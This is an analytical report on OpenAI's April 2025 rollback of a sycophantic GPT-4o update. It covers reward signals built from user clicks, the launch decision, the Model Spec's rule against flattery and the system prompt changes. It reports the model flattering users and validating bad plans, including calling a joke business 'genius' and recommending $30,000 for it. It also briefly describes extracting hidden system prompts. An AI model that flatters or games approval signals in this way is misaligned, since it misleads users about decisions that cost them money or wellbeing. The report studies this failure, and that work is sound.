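# The April 2025 ChatGPT sycophancy rollback as a dispute over norms learned from user feedback

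## What happened, and the terms needed to follow the dispute

In late April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and those ratings helped produce this behavior. Other users, and perhaps some of the same ones on reflection, objected to it. The dispute was over a pattern of behavior that nobody had written down as a rule.

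Sycophancy, the usual word for the fault, means flattering users, or agreeing with them when the facts or their interests call for correction. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the subject ties the word more closely to training, describing answers that exploit quirks in the people who evaluate them to look preferable without being better. The broader sense fits the complaints of 2025, since a user who gets false praise has the same grievance whatever produced it. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering users, the withdrawn version had validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

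### From release to rollback

OpenAI had put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and, by its own count, had since released five major updates aimed at personality and helpfulness. One came on March 27, 2025, when the company described the model as more intuitive, creative and collaborative. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation reprinted by the Malaysian paper The Star, reports that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails that month from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These warning signs came before the April update, so it cannot have caused them.

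OpenAI began rolling out the April version on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday, April 25. Altman announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality", in a post that Neowin (2025) reproduced. The April 25 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists better timing in saving memories about the user, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model "more proactive". It contains nothing about flattery or a new use of ratings in training. A week later OpenAI conceded that it had expected a fairly subtle update, had not announced it proactively and had put too little in the notes.

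On April 25 a post on X described the model as "feeling very yes-man like lately", and Altman replied that he agreed and would fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). The Decoder's report on the rollout said he admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for piling on praise. By the weekend the complaints had spread across X and Reddit. Users pointed out that the chatbot praised them regardless of what they said, Tom Gerken reported in the BBC's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*.

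On Sunday, April 27, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", and promised fixes that day and during the week. He also said, in the post as Fortune quoted it, that OpenAI would at some point share what it had learned. He blamed a couple of updates, and the user who prompted his first reply had written "lately" on the day the rollout finished. Both remarks suggest that the problem was older than the version OpenAI was about to withdraw, and going back one version could remove only what the last update had added. The company's later explanations dealt only with the April update.

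Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the set of instructions that the company places before every conversation and can rewrite without retraining the model. On Monday it began a rollback, which means replacing a released version with an earlier one. The rollback took around 24 hours because, OpenAI said, it needed to keep the service stable. On Tuesday Altman posted that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped paying users would follow later that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that all users had the older version by late Tuesday. The withdrawn model had been fully deployed for about three days when the rollback began.

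That same Tuesday, April 29, OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and on May 2 it published the longer account already mentioned. According to the first post, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. That figure covers the whole service, and OpenAI did not state in either post how many of those people had talked to the withdrawn version.

In this report, a contest is a public challenge in which people ask a developer to change a behavior and also to give reasons for it. Most complaints about software are only requests for a repair. The people who complained got a first change two days after the exchange on April 25 and a first set of reasons two days after that.

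### How OpenAI trains and checks an update

A chat model starts as a base model, a network trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant with a recognizable manner, and each update to GPT-4o involved a new round of it. OpenAI's engineers often test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one candidate for release.

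Post-training has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models, and learns to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and each response receives a score. The trainers then adjust the model to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. Over many repetitions, the model learns to do whatever tends to raise the score.

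The score comes from reward signals. OpenAI uses several at once, and in choosing them it asks whether answers are correct, whether they are helpful and safe, whether they fit its written guidelines, and whether users like them. The mix of signals and their relative weights, the company wrote, shape the behavior that results. It did not publish the weights or the formula, but the simplest version of such a scheme is a weighted sum:

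R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is an answer's score on one signal, each w is that signal's weight, and R is the total that training is meant to increase.

An invented example shows how much can depend on the weights. Suppose there are two signals, accuracy and user approval. A blunt, correct answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering, less accurate one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the blunt answer gets the higher total, 0.80 to 0.66. If both weights are 0.5, the flattering answer does, 0.75 to 0.65. The individual scores are the same in both cases, so changing the weights is enough to make the model learn to flatter, although no one has instructed it to and perhaps no one has noticed.

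Thumbs data are the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that users leave on individual ChatGPT answers. Preference data record which of two or more answers a person chose as better. Both show what someone liked at a single moment, but they don't show whether that person wants every reply, to everyone, to be like that. The same person can approve of an encouraging answer on Monday and be sick of encouragement by Friday without being inconsistent.

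After training a candidate model, OpenAI checks it in several ways. Offline evaluations run the model on fixed sets of test questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, as a proxy for how useful it is to real people. Safety evaluations can block a release, and in April 2025 they mostly covered the harm a malicious user might do, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. In what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talk with the model and judge how it behaves, to catch what the automated checks miss. The company describes this work as partly a matter of taste.

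The last check is an A/B test, which compares how different groups of users respond to different versions of the model. OpenAI runs it with a small number of users and looks at thumbs data, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. For the April update, the company had also added a reward signal built from thumbs data, so users' clicks helped both to train the model and to judge it. The second use is a weak check on the first, because a model that has learned to please people who click will tend to do well when more people click. The hands-on testers were better placed to notice this kind of fault because they judged the model against stated values and did not have to rely on whether they had enjoyed the conversation.

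### Where a behavior can be set

A developer can set a model's behavior through a published rule, a system prompt or reward signals. Each puts outsiders in a very different position.

A published rule is a statement of intended behavior that outsiders can read and cite. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should follow instructions, handle dangerous requests and treat the truth. The edition dated April 11 (OpenAI, 2025) was two weeks old when the update went out. OpenAI said it published the document to be open about how it shapes its models and to invite public discussion, and it waived copyright so that anyone could reuse the text. It also warned that the models in service did not yet fully match the document. OpenAI had already prohibited sycophancy in the Model Spec, so the April update followed an unwritten norm.

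OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company writes the Spec mainly for people and only secondarily for the model, and that readers can use it to judge whether something a model does is "a bug or a feature". A user who dislikes a model's manner can therefore point to a sentence in the Spec and call the behavior a breach, instead of only reporting a dislike. This helps users only up to a point, because OpenAI decides whether the behavior or the Spec should change. In the same essay, the company acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behavior at odds with the Spec, and says that it then works to adjust one or the other.

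The system prompt is also made of sentences, but OpenAI did not write them for the public. The April 2025 Spec classes system messages as privileged and gives them the highest level of authority, above anything a user types. A model that follows the Spec will refuse to reveal these messages to users, even though they govern the replies users receive. In one of the Spec's examples, a system message forbids the word "delve". If a user asks whether the instructions contain that word, the model should decline to answer, whether or not they do.

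In the last days of April, an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, wrote on X that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote. He was describing Sunday night's change to the system prompt, but OpenAI published neither the old wording nor the new. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) could compare the two in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* only because someone known for getting round chatbots' restrictions had extracted both. The old prompt told the model to try to "match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison at first blamed the old wording, partly because it was one of the few sentences he could read. He later added a correction saying OpenAI had confirmed that the phrase was not the cause and that the new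 prompt was a stopgap until the rollback was done. He also noted that Anthropic, a rival developer, publishes its system prompts, and wished that OpenAI would do the same.

Reward signals are even harder to inspect, since even a leak would not reveal a rule in words. It might reveal scores and weights, and a reader would have to work out, or find out by experiment, what conduct they favor. Agreement with the published Model Spec is one of several things OpenAI considers when it chooses the signals. Even if the Spec forbids flattery outright, user approval can still outweigh that rule in the total score, as in the example above, where the blunt answer lost.

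Such training may produce a feedback-trained norm, which is a regular pattern in a model's behavior that comes from training on people's ratings or choices rather than from a stated rule. It is called a norm because it settles how the model treats people across many conversations, as a house style or a custom of politeness would. It has no author who can say what was meant by it, and the people whose clicks shaped it rated single answers and never saw the whole pattern. Those who objected in April could quote OpenAI's published rule against what the model did, but they had no text of the norm it was following and depended on the company to explain where that norm came from. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI named thumbs data as one likely contributor among several.

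## What OpenAI and its employees said went wrong

OpenAI and its employees gave three explanations within a week. Aidan McLaughlin, whom Georgetown Law identifies as a model designer at the company, first blamed a system message, which neither of the company's two posts lists as a cause. On April 29, OpenAI wrote that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. On May 2, it gave an early assessment that several changes might have combined to cause the sycophancy. Reporters for the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal later obtained fuller accounts from employees.

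Nearly everything known about the cause comes from people who worked at OpenAI, some of whom could see training data, reward weights and test results that nobody else could. The company had an interest in showing that it understood the fault and could be trusted with the next update. Its admissions that it had no test for sycophancy and launched despite its testers' doubts are more believable than its assurances because they went against that interest. The employees who talked to reporters did so months later, when families of ChatGPT users were suing the company, and anyone who had argued against the release had reason to remember their objections as clear.

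### One cause or several

In the first post, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up is short-term feedback because the user gives it right after reading the answer. Someone whose business plan ChatGPT has praised may click thumbs-up and learn months later that the plan was poor, but the rating won't reflect their disappointment.

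OpenAI's proposed remedy shows how narrow this diagnosis was. The company said it would revise how it collects feedback and give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, so users' satisfaction would still shape the model, but over a longer period. OpenAI also said that a single default personality could not suit every user's preferences. That is surely true of warmth or chattiness, but it does little to excuse false praise, since a bad plan fails regardless of the tone its owner prefers.

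Three days later, OpenAI gave a longer list of causes in a second post. It wrote that the April update had combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, "among others". Each had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI said each "may have played a part" in tipping the model toward sycophancy when the changes were combined. Its main example was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI defended the signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

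OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said the newly added user feedback, which can sometimes favor agreeable answers, had likely amplified the shift.

The two posts' accounts of feedback are compatible. When a model is trained on a weighted total of reward signals, giving one signal more weight reduces the others' share, so relying too much on feedback and weakening the primary signal may be the same change. Memory and fresher data are harder to fit into this account because neither is a reward signal, and OpenAI did not explain how either could weaken one. It said that memory had made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. It said nothing more about fresher data. It also did not identify the primary signal, so readers cannot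 tell whether experts' ratings, the Model Spec or something else had limited flattery before April.

OpenAI named three changes but explained how only one of them, the training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, could lead to flattery. That signal is therefore the best-supported cause of the three, though OpenAI never claimed that it would have been enough alone.

Individual employees gave simpler explanations. Between the two posts, Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, told users on Reddit that the company had not built "enough nuance" into its use of feedback such as thumbs-up clicks, according to ISPR's *Perils of presence* (2025), a repost of press coverage from that week. In July, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said on a podcast that OpenAI (2025) produces that the company had trained the model to prefer answers that would draw more thumbs-up clicks, and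 that such training can make a model more sycophantic "if balanced incorrectly". He did not mention memory or fresher data, but the interviewer had asked for a brief example, so OpenAI may not have ruled them out.

The New York Times investigation, which the Khaleej Times reprinted, gives the firmest explanation. Its reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously because they feared for their jobs. On Monday, April 28, teams met in an improvised war room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters to find out what had gone wrong with the April version, which staff called HH. In the Times's account, they found that "the culprit" was the excessive weight they had given in training to exchanges that users liked.

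The reporters give the number of sources for several other claims in the story, but for this one they give neither a number nor a name. If the teams did reach such a definite finding at the start of the week, OpenAI had made it less clear by Friday. The first finding may also have been too simple, and the second post may have corrected it.

### The decision to launch

OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before the release. According to the Times, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o from slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. They then gave these to some users in an A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred the responses from one version, HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

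OpenAI itself wrote only that the A/B tests seemed to show that the small number of users who tried the model liked it. The daily return rate that employees described is a commercial measure. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that in early 2023 the company had hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the product, and that some colleagues could not see why it mattered. By April 2025, when Turley was overseeing the GPT-4o update, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

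On OpenAI's podcast, Turley said the company did not optimize for time spent. He said it cared about long-term retention, and gave the example of a user who comes back three months later. He may well have meant it, but the metric that favored HH was daily return, and a chatbot that people reopen every morning because it flatters them would score well on that measure.

The offline evaluations, including those that tested behavior, also generally looked good. But none of OpenAI's deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, so the good results gave little information about it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The Times reported that OpenAI was already preparing tests for sycophancy and that Anthropic had built one in 2022.

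Some hands-on testers had indicated that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI said it had to decide whether to withhold an update with positive evaluations and A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI overstated the contrast between its testers' subjective judgments and its positive metrics, since a click in an A/B test also records how someone felt about an answer. Counting many clicks measures precisely how much people liked the model, but not whether their preferences were a good guide to what they needed. There were fewer testers, but they had the Model Spec to judge by, and OpenAI eventually conceded that they had noticed a problem its other measures missed.

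A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. Chen said on the podcast that only a small fraction of "power users" had flagged the sycophancy and that many ordinary users had not noticed it. He offered this as evidence that OpenAI had caught the problem early, a conclusion he had an interest in. But if he was right about the users, adding more of them to the test would have produced the same approval with a smaller margin of error.

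Accounts differ on how much the testers had noticed. OpenAI wrote in the second post that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team that ran the hands-on test, told the Times that HH had seemed off to the team. The Times wrote that the model tried too hard to prolong conversations and affirmed users in extravagant terms. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

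Both accounts could be true. The channel may not have been part of the formal test, or the testers may have discussed sycophancy there but reported only a problem of tone to the people who approved the release. Excessive validation is partly a matter of tone, so two people could have described the same observation differently. But if the team opened the channel before the release to discuss HH, and the people who approved the release knew about it, then OpenAI's sentence is misleading. The Times describes the channel before it describes the release, but doesn't give a date. The messages and the testers' reports are not public, and none of the published accounts resolves the conflict.

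What kind of failure this was depends on whether anyone at OpenAI had named the fault. If nobody had, OpenAI lacked a way to detect it. If Model Behavior had, the company was warned but gave more weight to users' approval, as measured by an A/B test. In that case, OpenAI's own employees were the first to object to the unwritten norm, and the published rule supported them.

OpenAI wrote "we" throughout and did not identify who made the decision. The Times reported only that "performance metrics won out over vibes". In July 2025 Georgetown Law still listed the approval process, the person accountable for it and the performance threshold for deployment as open questions. Jang led the team that had doubted HH and also helped explain its release to the public. She was well placed to know what the objection had been, but working for OpenAI may have affected how she described it.

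### How far back training on user feedback went

The two posts are hard to reconcile on whether training on thumbs data was new. In the first, OpenAI described it in the present tense as part of its ordinary method, saying that it starts with the principles in the Model Spec and teaches its models to apply them using signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In the second, OpenAI wrote that the April update "introduced an additional reward signal" based on the same clicks.

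Both accounts could be true. OpenAI might have used the clicks earlier to select training examples and made them a separate reward only in April. Or an older reward signal might already have drawn on them before the company added the new one. OpenAI did not say which, and Chen gave no date for the training for thumbs-up clicks. The timing affects what a rollback could achieve. Going back one version removed the practice if OpenAI began rewarding clicks in April, but if it began earlier, the older version had also learned from them, perhaps to a lesser extent.

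A December 2025 Wall Street Journal story by Sam Schechner and colleagues points to a longer history and a different kind of feedback. Low (2025) reposted the story on his blog in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. People involved in training described an approach known internally as LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two answers and recorded which they preferred, which produced preference data rather than thumbs data.

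One of the people explained how such choices are used in training. Engineers first train a language model to match users' preferences in side-by-side comparisons. They can then put that model into the training algorithm and "max out the score". The model can score far more answers than any group of users could read, and the chatbot learns to write answers the model scores highly, including flattering ones if the users' choices favored flattery.

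By this account, OpenAI had trained versions of GPT-4o heavily on user signals before releasing the model in May 2024. These versions showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected when OpenAI placed one anonymously on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for one. That success led engineers to keep relying on the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. Daily active users also rose, an increase that one person who had worked on the model called a "wow" bump.

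The Journal repeated the central claim in February 2026, when OpenAI was about to retire GPT-4o. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, as carried by the Greek outlet To Vima, describes researchers showing users millions of comparisons between slightly different answers and training updates to GPT-4o on the results. The Journal attributed this to people who had "previously" spoken to it, so the February story should not count as independent confirmation. The newspaper also disclosed that its owner, News Corp, has a content-licensing partnership with OpenAI. If that tie affected the coverage, it probably made it more favorable to OpenAI, yet these passages are critical of the company.

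Neither story establishes that LUPO shaped HH in particular, because the reporters wrote about updates in general. If it did, OpenAI's posts left out a large part of the feedback, since they mentioned side-by-side preferences only as a way to judge a candidate in an A/B test, never as training material. If the model had been learning sycophancy since before its release, the problem would not have begun or ended with one update. That would fit Altman's complaint, quoted by Fortune, about "the last couple of" updates, and the Times's inclusion of GG, the March version that OpenAI restored, among the sycophantic ones.

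OpenAI's reply to the Journal in December did not contradict the employees' main point. A spokeswoman said the company carefully balances user feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing. The company also said it had adjusted its training so that feedback signals would not have too much influence in later models. Altman had just told staff in a memo that the first priority for ChatGPT was "better use of user signals", which the Journal understood to include one-click feedback. OpenAI's leaders evidently thought the problem in April was how much weight user feedback had received, and saw no reason to stop using it.

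### What nobody outside can check

To choose between these accounts, an outsider would first want to know which clicks and comparisons went into training and how often the more flattering answer won. OpenAI published none of this feedback data with either post. The outsider would next want the weight on each reward signal before and after the April update. Comparing those weights would show whether the primary signal had lost influence, how much of that loss came from the thumbs signal, and whether the thumbs signal was new.

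Even with the model's weights, researchers would need an ablation to find out how much each change contributed to the flattery. They would have to retrain the model with one change removed at a time and measure sycophancy in each version. The three changes that OpenAI named allow eight possible versions, including the one with none of them. If the unnamed "others" came to only two more, there would be 32.

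OpenAI often tests adjustments separately, so it may well have built versions of the model with a single change. But each looked beneficial on the measures OpenAI used, and the company had no deployment test for sycophancy at the time. OpenAI believes a combination of changes caused the fault. If so, the versions with two changes are the ones to examine, and the company reported no results for any of them.

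If engineers did make many candidates from slightly different recipes, it may be easier for OpenAI to test the losing candidates for sycophancy and see which recipes produced the most flattery. It may have done this privately. In a July 2025 brief on the episode, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged separate verification of them. It also asked how the April version had scored on OpenAI's own safety measures compared with earlier models, since OpenAI had not given those figures in either post.

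## What the written rules said about flattery

The April version broke a rule that OpenAI had published, though outsiders could not inspect the reward weights behind that version. The April 11 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". It explains that sycophancy erodes trust and adds that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time".

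OpenAI's written rule on sycophancy was about ten weeks old when the update went out. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which announced the first Spec in May 2024, listed default behaviors such as expressing uncertainty and not trying to change anyone's mind, but none about flattery. The sycophancy section appears in the February 12 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), and the company kept the wording unchanged into April. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* quoted a line from the section before GPT-4.5 came out in late February, and said it was unclear whether the coming models would follow the new guidelines.

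OpenAI did change a related rule, on lying. In February it allowed the "white lies" that a good conversational partner needs to tell, as long as they stayed within the limits of the sycophancy section. In April it ruled out even the small untruths people tell to make each other feel better. The model could still answer "how are you?" naturally, since nobody would take the answer as a claim to be human. Both editions include the example of a user who has cheated on a girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive them. The model may sympathize and offer to talk about rebuilding trust, but it may not say it is sure she will forgive them.

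OpenAI tightened its written rule on comforting falsehoods two weeks before it released a model that told more of them. The tighter rule may not have applied to that model. Under the Spec, a model should follow the edition it learned in training and ignore earlier or later ones, and OpenAI did not say which edition it had used for the April version. If it used the February edition, the model was still allowed to tell some white lies. The sycophancy section applied either way, because its wording was the same in both editions.

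### Facts, opinions and critiques

OpenAI wrote that the facts in an answer to an objective question should not vary with the user's phrasing. If the user adds an opinion, the model may ask about it or sympathize with it, but should not change its position "solely to agree with the user". An outsider can test this by asking the same question twice with opposite slants and comparing the facts in the two answers. The word "solely" rightly allows the model to change its position in response to a good argument, which users sometimes have. A single conversation won't always show whether the model changed its position because of the argument or only to agree.

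Subjective questions have no such test. For these, the model should explain how it interpreted the question, state its assumptions and give its reasons. If someone asks for a critique of their work or ideas, it should give constructive feedback and act as a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise".

OpenAI's examples are less clear than the rule. In one, a user gives a short definition of the electoral college, says it seems "kind of bad" and asks what the model thinks. OpenAI approves of a reply that calls the definition accurate and suggests what a longer one might include. Another reply calls the definition great and says it would change nothing. OpenAI labels this reply sycophantic, although it contradicts the user. A third reply agrees with the user that the definition is lacking, and OpenAI faults it only for not being constructive. The labels make sense if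 the user wrote the definition and was being modest, but this isn't clear from the example. Two people who had read the rule and its examples could still disagree about which of these replies was flattering.

### Who can set the rule aside

Each section of the Spec has a level of authority. In April 2025 the levels, from highest to lowest, were Platform, Developer, User and Guideline. Neither users nor developers (the people and companies that build products on OpenAI's models) could override Platform sections. OpenAI put the sycophancy section at User level, so both developers and users could override it, but only with an explicit instruction.

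A Guideline is easier to override, because context alone can do it. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. The company wrote that it preferred to put as many instructions as possible at this level, to avoid being paternalistic, but it made an exception for the rule against flattery. Flattery is therefore harder to switch on than, for example, an overconfident tone, because the advice on expressing uncertainty is only a Guideline.

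If a poet asks to hear only what works in a poem, the model can give only praise. A company can build a motivational coach that cheers at everything, and its customers might not know that it had turned off the default against flattery. OpenAI concedes that users might not know about the instruction in a similar case, where a developer tells the model to argue against affirmative action. But a hopeful tone, or a mention of the months someone has spent on a novel, isn't an explicit instruction. Neither is a history of enjoying compliments. This matters because OpenAI named memory among the April changes, and a model that flattered users because they had seemed to like praise in earlier chats would be treating a hint as an instruction.

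The same reasoning counts against using thumbs data, since a click isn't an explicit instruction either. A request for flattery also affects only that user's conversations, while a reward signal built from clicks can change the default for everyone, including people who have never clicked. OpenAI did not breach the authority levels by training on clicks, because the levels govern how a model ranks instructions, not how the company trains it. But the update gave users flattery that, under the written rules, they should have had to request.

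### A café for soggy cereal

ChatGPT reportedly told a user who pitched a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea "has potential". That is mild praise, and the rule settles only some of the questions about it.

The rule begins with a ban on flattering users or agreeing with them "all the time". One encouraging phrase doesn't prove a violation. An outsider would have to submit a range of pitches, from good to terrible, and count how many were described as having potential. If all of them were, the description would be meaningless.

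The requirement about facts hardly applies to the phrase itself, but it would apply to the rest of a longer reply. Figures for rent, ingredients and likely demand should be the same whether the user calls the café a lifelong dream or a brother-in-law's silly scheme. If the model described the market as healthy in the first case and hopeless in the second, it would clearly breach the requirement, whatever one thought of the café idea.

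The opinion that the café "has potential" should come with its assumptions and reasons, because the café might have potential as a chain or as a joke that fills a shop for one month. A reply that says only that it "has potential" doesn't meet this requirement, even if the idea is brilliant.

If the user wanted feedback, the model should also have mentioned a problem or two, most obviously that anybody can make soggy cereal at home by waiting. Leaving that out might also break OpenAI's rule against lying, which covers deliberately withholding something that would materially change what the user understands. It is harder to establish whether "has potential" was itself a white lie. A tester could present the same plan as a stranger's, or ask the model to rank it among ten others. If the plan came last every time, the phrase was probably a white lie.

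The written rule can't settle whether the café is a good idea, how much its novelty should weigh against its few customers, or whether "has potential" is a fair summary of a plan with one attraction and four problems. These remain matters of taste. The rule also sets no limit on compliments.

OpenAI's haiku example shows how generous the standard is. A user asks for an opinion on "10:30 pm, hotel room, mcrib fries & mcflurry". The reply OpenAI approves of calls the poem fun, relatable and "unique and evocative", suggests adding a sensory detail, and says it's perfectly fine that the poem departs from the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern. The reply OpenAI rejects is shorter and praises the poem in much the same terms. The only fault OpenAI lists is that it doesn't mention the syllables. Anyone can confirm the departure by counting, since the three phrases have five, three and seven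 syllables.

By that standard, a glowing reply about the café could pass if it included a sentence about the cereal people already have at home. Someone tired of praise might find even the approved haiku reply too sweet, and the Spec would give them little help. The café also carries higher stakes than the haiku, since its owner could lose their savings. Under a separate Guideline that covers this in part, the model should briefly and respectfully point out when a conversation seems to be going against a user's long-term goals, then leave the decision to the user.

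Judging some replies from that week depends much less on taste. Willison's *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”* quotes ChatGPT's reply to a Reddit user who had pitched a business selling literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea "genius" and told the user they had "clearly thought through every critical piece", including safety and production. According to the title of the Reddit post, it also recommended putting $30,000 into the business. People can argue about whether a gag gift would sell, but a reader could check whether the pitch dealt with production and safety, because the user shared the prompt. The user may well have been joking, and OpenAI does permit untruths where nobody would reasonably expect the truth, as in satire, but that defense is weaker when the reply recommends spending a specific sum.

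### The system prompt before and after April 27

The other written instructions were in ChatGPT's system prompt, whose old and new versions Willison had compared. In the old version, besides the line about the user's vibe, OpenAI told the model to adapt to the user's "tone and preference" over the course of a conversation, to keep things natural and to show genuine curiosity. In the new version, besides banning flattery, OpenAI told the model to engage "warmly yet honestly" and to maintain professionalism and "grounded honesty".

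The old passage was mostly about how the model should speak. A model could have followed both the passage and the Spec, for example by picking up a user's slang while still warning them that their café would lose money. The word "preference" was risky because many people prefer good news. If the passage had conflicted with the Spec's sycophancy section, the passage should have taken precedence, because system messages had Platform authority and the section had only User authority.

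That ranking also made the new prompt stricter than the published rule. Under the Spec, a user could explicitly ask for flattery and get it. Once OpenAI put the ban in a system message, a model that followed the order of authority would have had to refuse. With the new prompt, OpenAI also no longer had to rely on what the model had learned in training.

Recovered prompts need some caution. To extract one, a person coaxes the model into repeating the text that precedes the conversation. The model generates this repetition as it generates everything else, so it can skip lines, paraphrase or invent. It is also supposed to resist such requests. In the April Spec, OpenAI ranked an outright lie as better than revealing confidential information, so an accurate extraction depends on the model failing to follow its instructions.

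Some evidence supports the reported prompt. McLaughlin and OpenAI both confirmed that the prompt had changed, and OpenAI denied that "match the user's vibe" had caused the problem, which suggests that the phrase was in the prompt. This evidence does not confirm the rest of the wording or show that every user had the same prompt.

The recovered text was more reliable than Willison's first conclusion about it. In his correction, he also mentions reports from other observers that the phrase was in use long before the sycophancy appeared. An old instruction can't by itself explain a sudden change, though a newly trained model might have applied it more strongly than earlier models did. Testing that would require running the April model with and without the phrase, which outsiders could not do once OpenAI had withdrawn the model.

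### Later editions, and a late test

After the rollback, OpenAI kept the sycophancy section's wording, examples and User level in the October 2025 edition, along with the ban on white lies, but it changed the surrounding text. A new introduction to the part on honesty describes an assistant that is "not afraid to respectfully disagree with the user". The rule on lying now also requires the model to be open about possible side effects of its advice, which would give the café's founder a stronger claim to hear about the risks.

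OpenAI also changed the order of authority. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had argued in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the February edition invited nasty conflicts because it had nothing above Platform to guard the system. In September 2025 OpenAI renamed the top level Root and placed it above system messages, which had shared its rank. In October it added a Root-level section on users' ties to other people, which discourages language that could foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. It also extended the guidance on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, so that the model should acknowledge a distressed person's feelings without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs. Users cannot switch off the section on real-world ties, but they can still get ordinary flattery by asking for it.

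OpenAI mentions no change to the rule on flattery in its summaries of the two editions since then. The December 2025 changes mainly concern teenagers, with minor edits elsewhere. The August 18, 2026 edition clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This bears on the factual half of the rule, because a model that accepts a false premise is agreeing with the user about a fact. Summaries can omit small wording changes, so they are weaker evidence than the October text.

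OpenAI's written rules on flattery barely changed between February and October 2025, but the model's behavior changed a lot in April and then partly changed back. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside study of how well models follow their developers' published specifications, uses the April update as an example of a gap between specification and behavior. The study appeared in September, five months after users had noticed the gap.

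Publishing the rule could not have closed that gap unless someone tested the model against it, and OpenAI launched the update with no deployment test for sycophancy. But after the launch, the published rule made it hard for the company to defend the model's new manner as a matter of style, whether or not the people complaining had read the document.

OpenAI published its first tests covering the whole Spec in March 2026, almost two years after the Spec's first edition. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations covering 225 requirements. GPT-5 Thinking scores each reply from 1 to 7 five times, and a reply counts as compliant if its median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases, GPT-5 Instant in 82 percent and GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent.

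Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since they don't reflect how important each case is or how often it comes up. They also expected some of the improvement, because OpenAI had revised the Spec after training the older models. The tests average fewer than three conversations per requirement, all of them simple, unlike the long, personal exchanges in which flattery can build up. Guo and Wolfe don't specify which version of GPT-4o they tested, and their discussion gives no separate result for sycophancy. The 72 percent therefore can't show whether the version OpenAI restored in April 2025 followed the rule better than the one it withdrew.

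## How users made their complaint

OpenAI launched the April version of ChatGPT without a test for sycophancy, so users supplied the first public evidence of the problem. They did so over a few days, mostly with screenshots, and Altman agreed with them before OpenAI had explained anything.

### From suspicion to reply

Altman had announced a better personality, and the release notes mentioned only subtle changes, so users had to work out from ChatGPT's answers what was different. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) recalls asking ChatGPT for feedback on ideas for an outline. The answers grew more extravagant until it called her material "a game-changer". She enjoyed this until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate.

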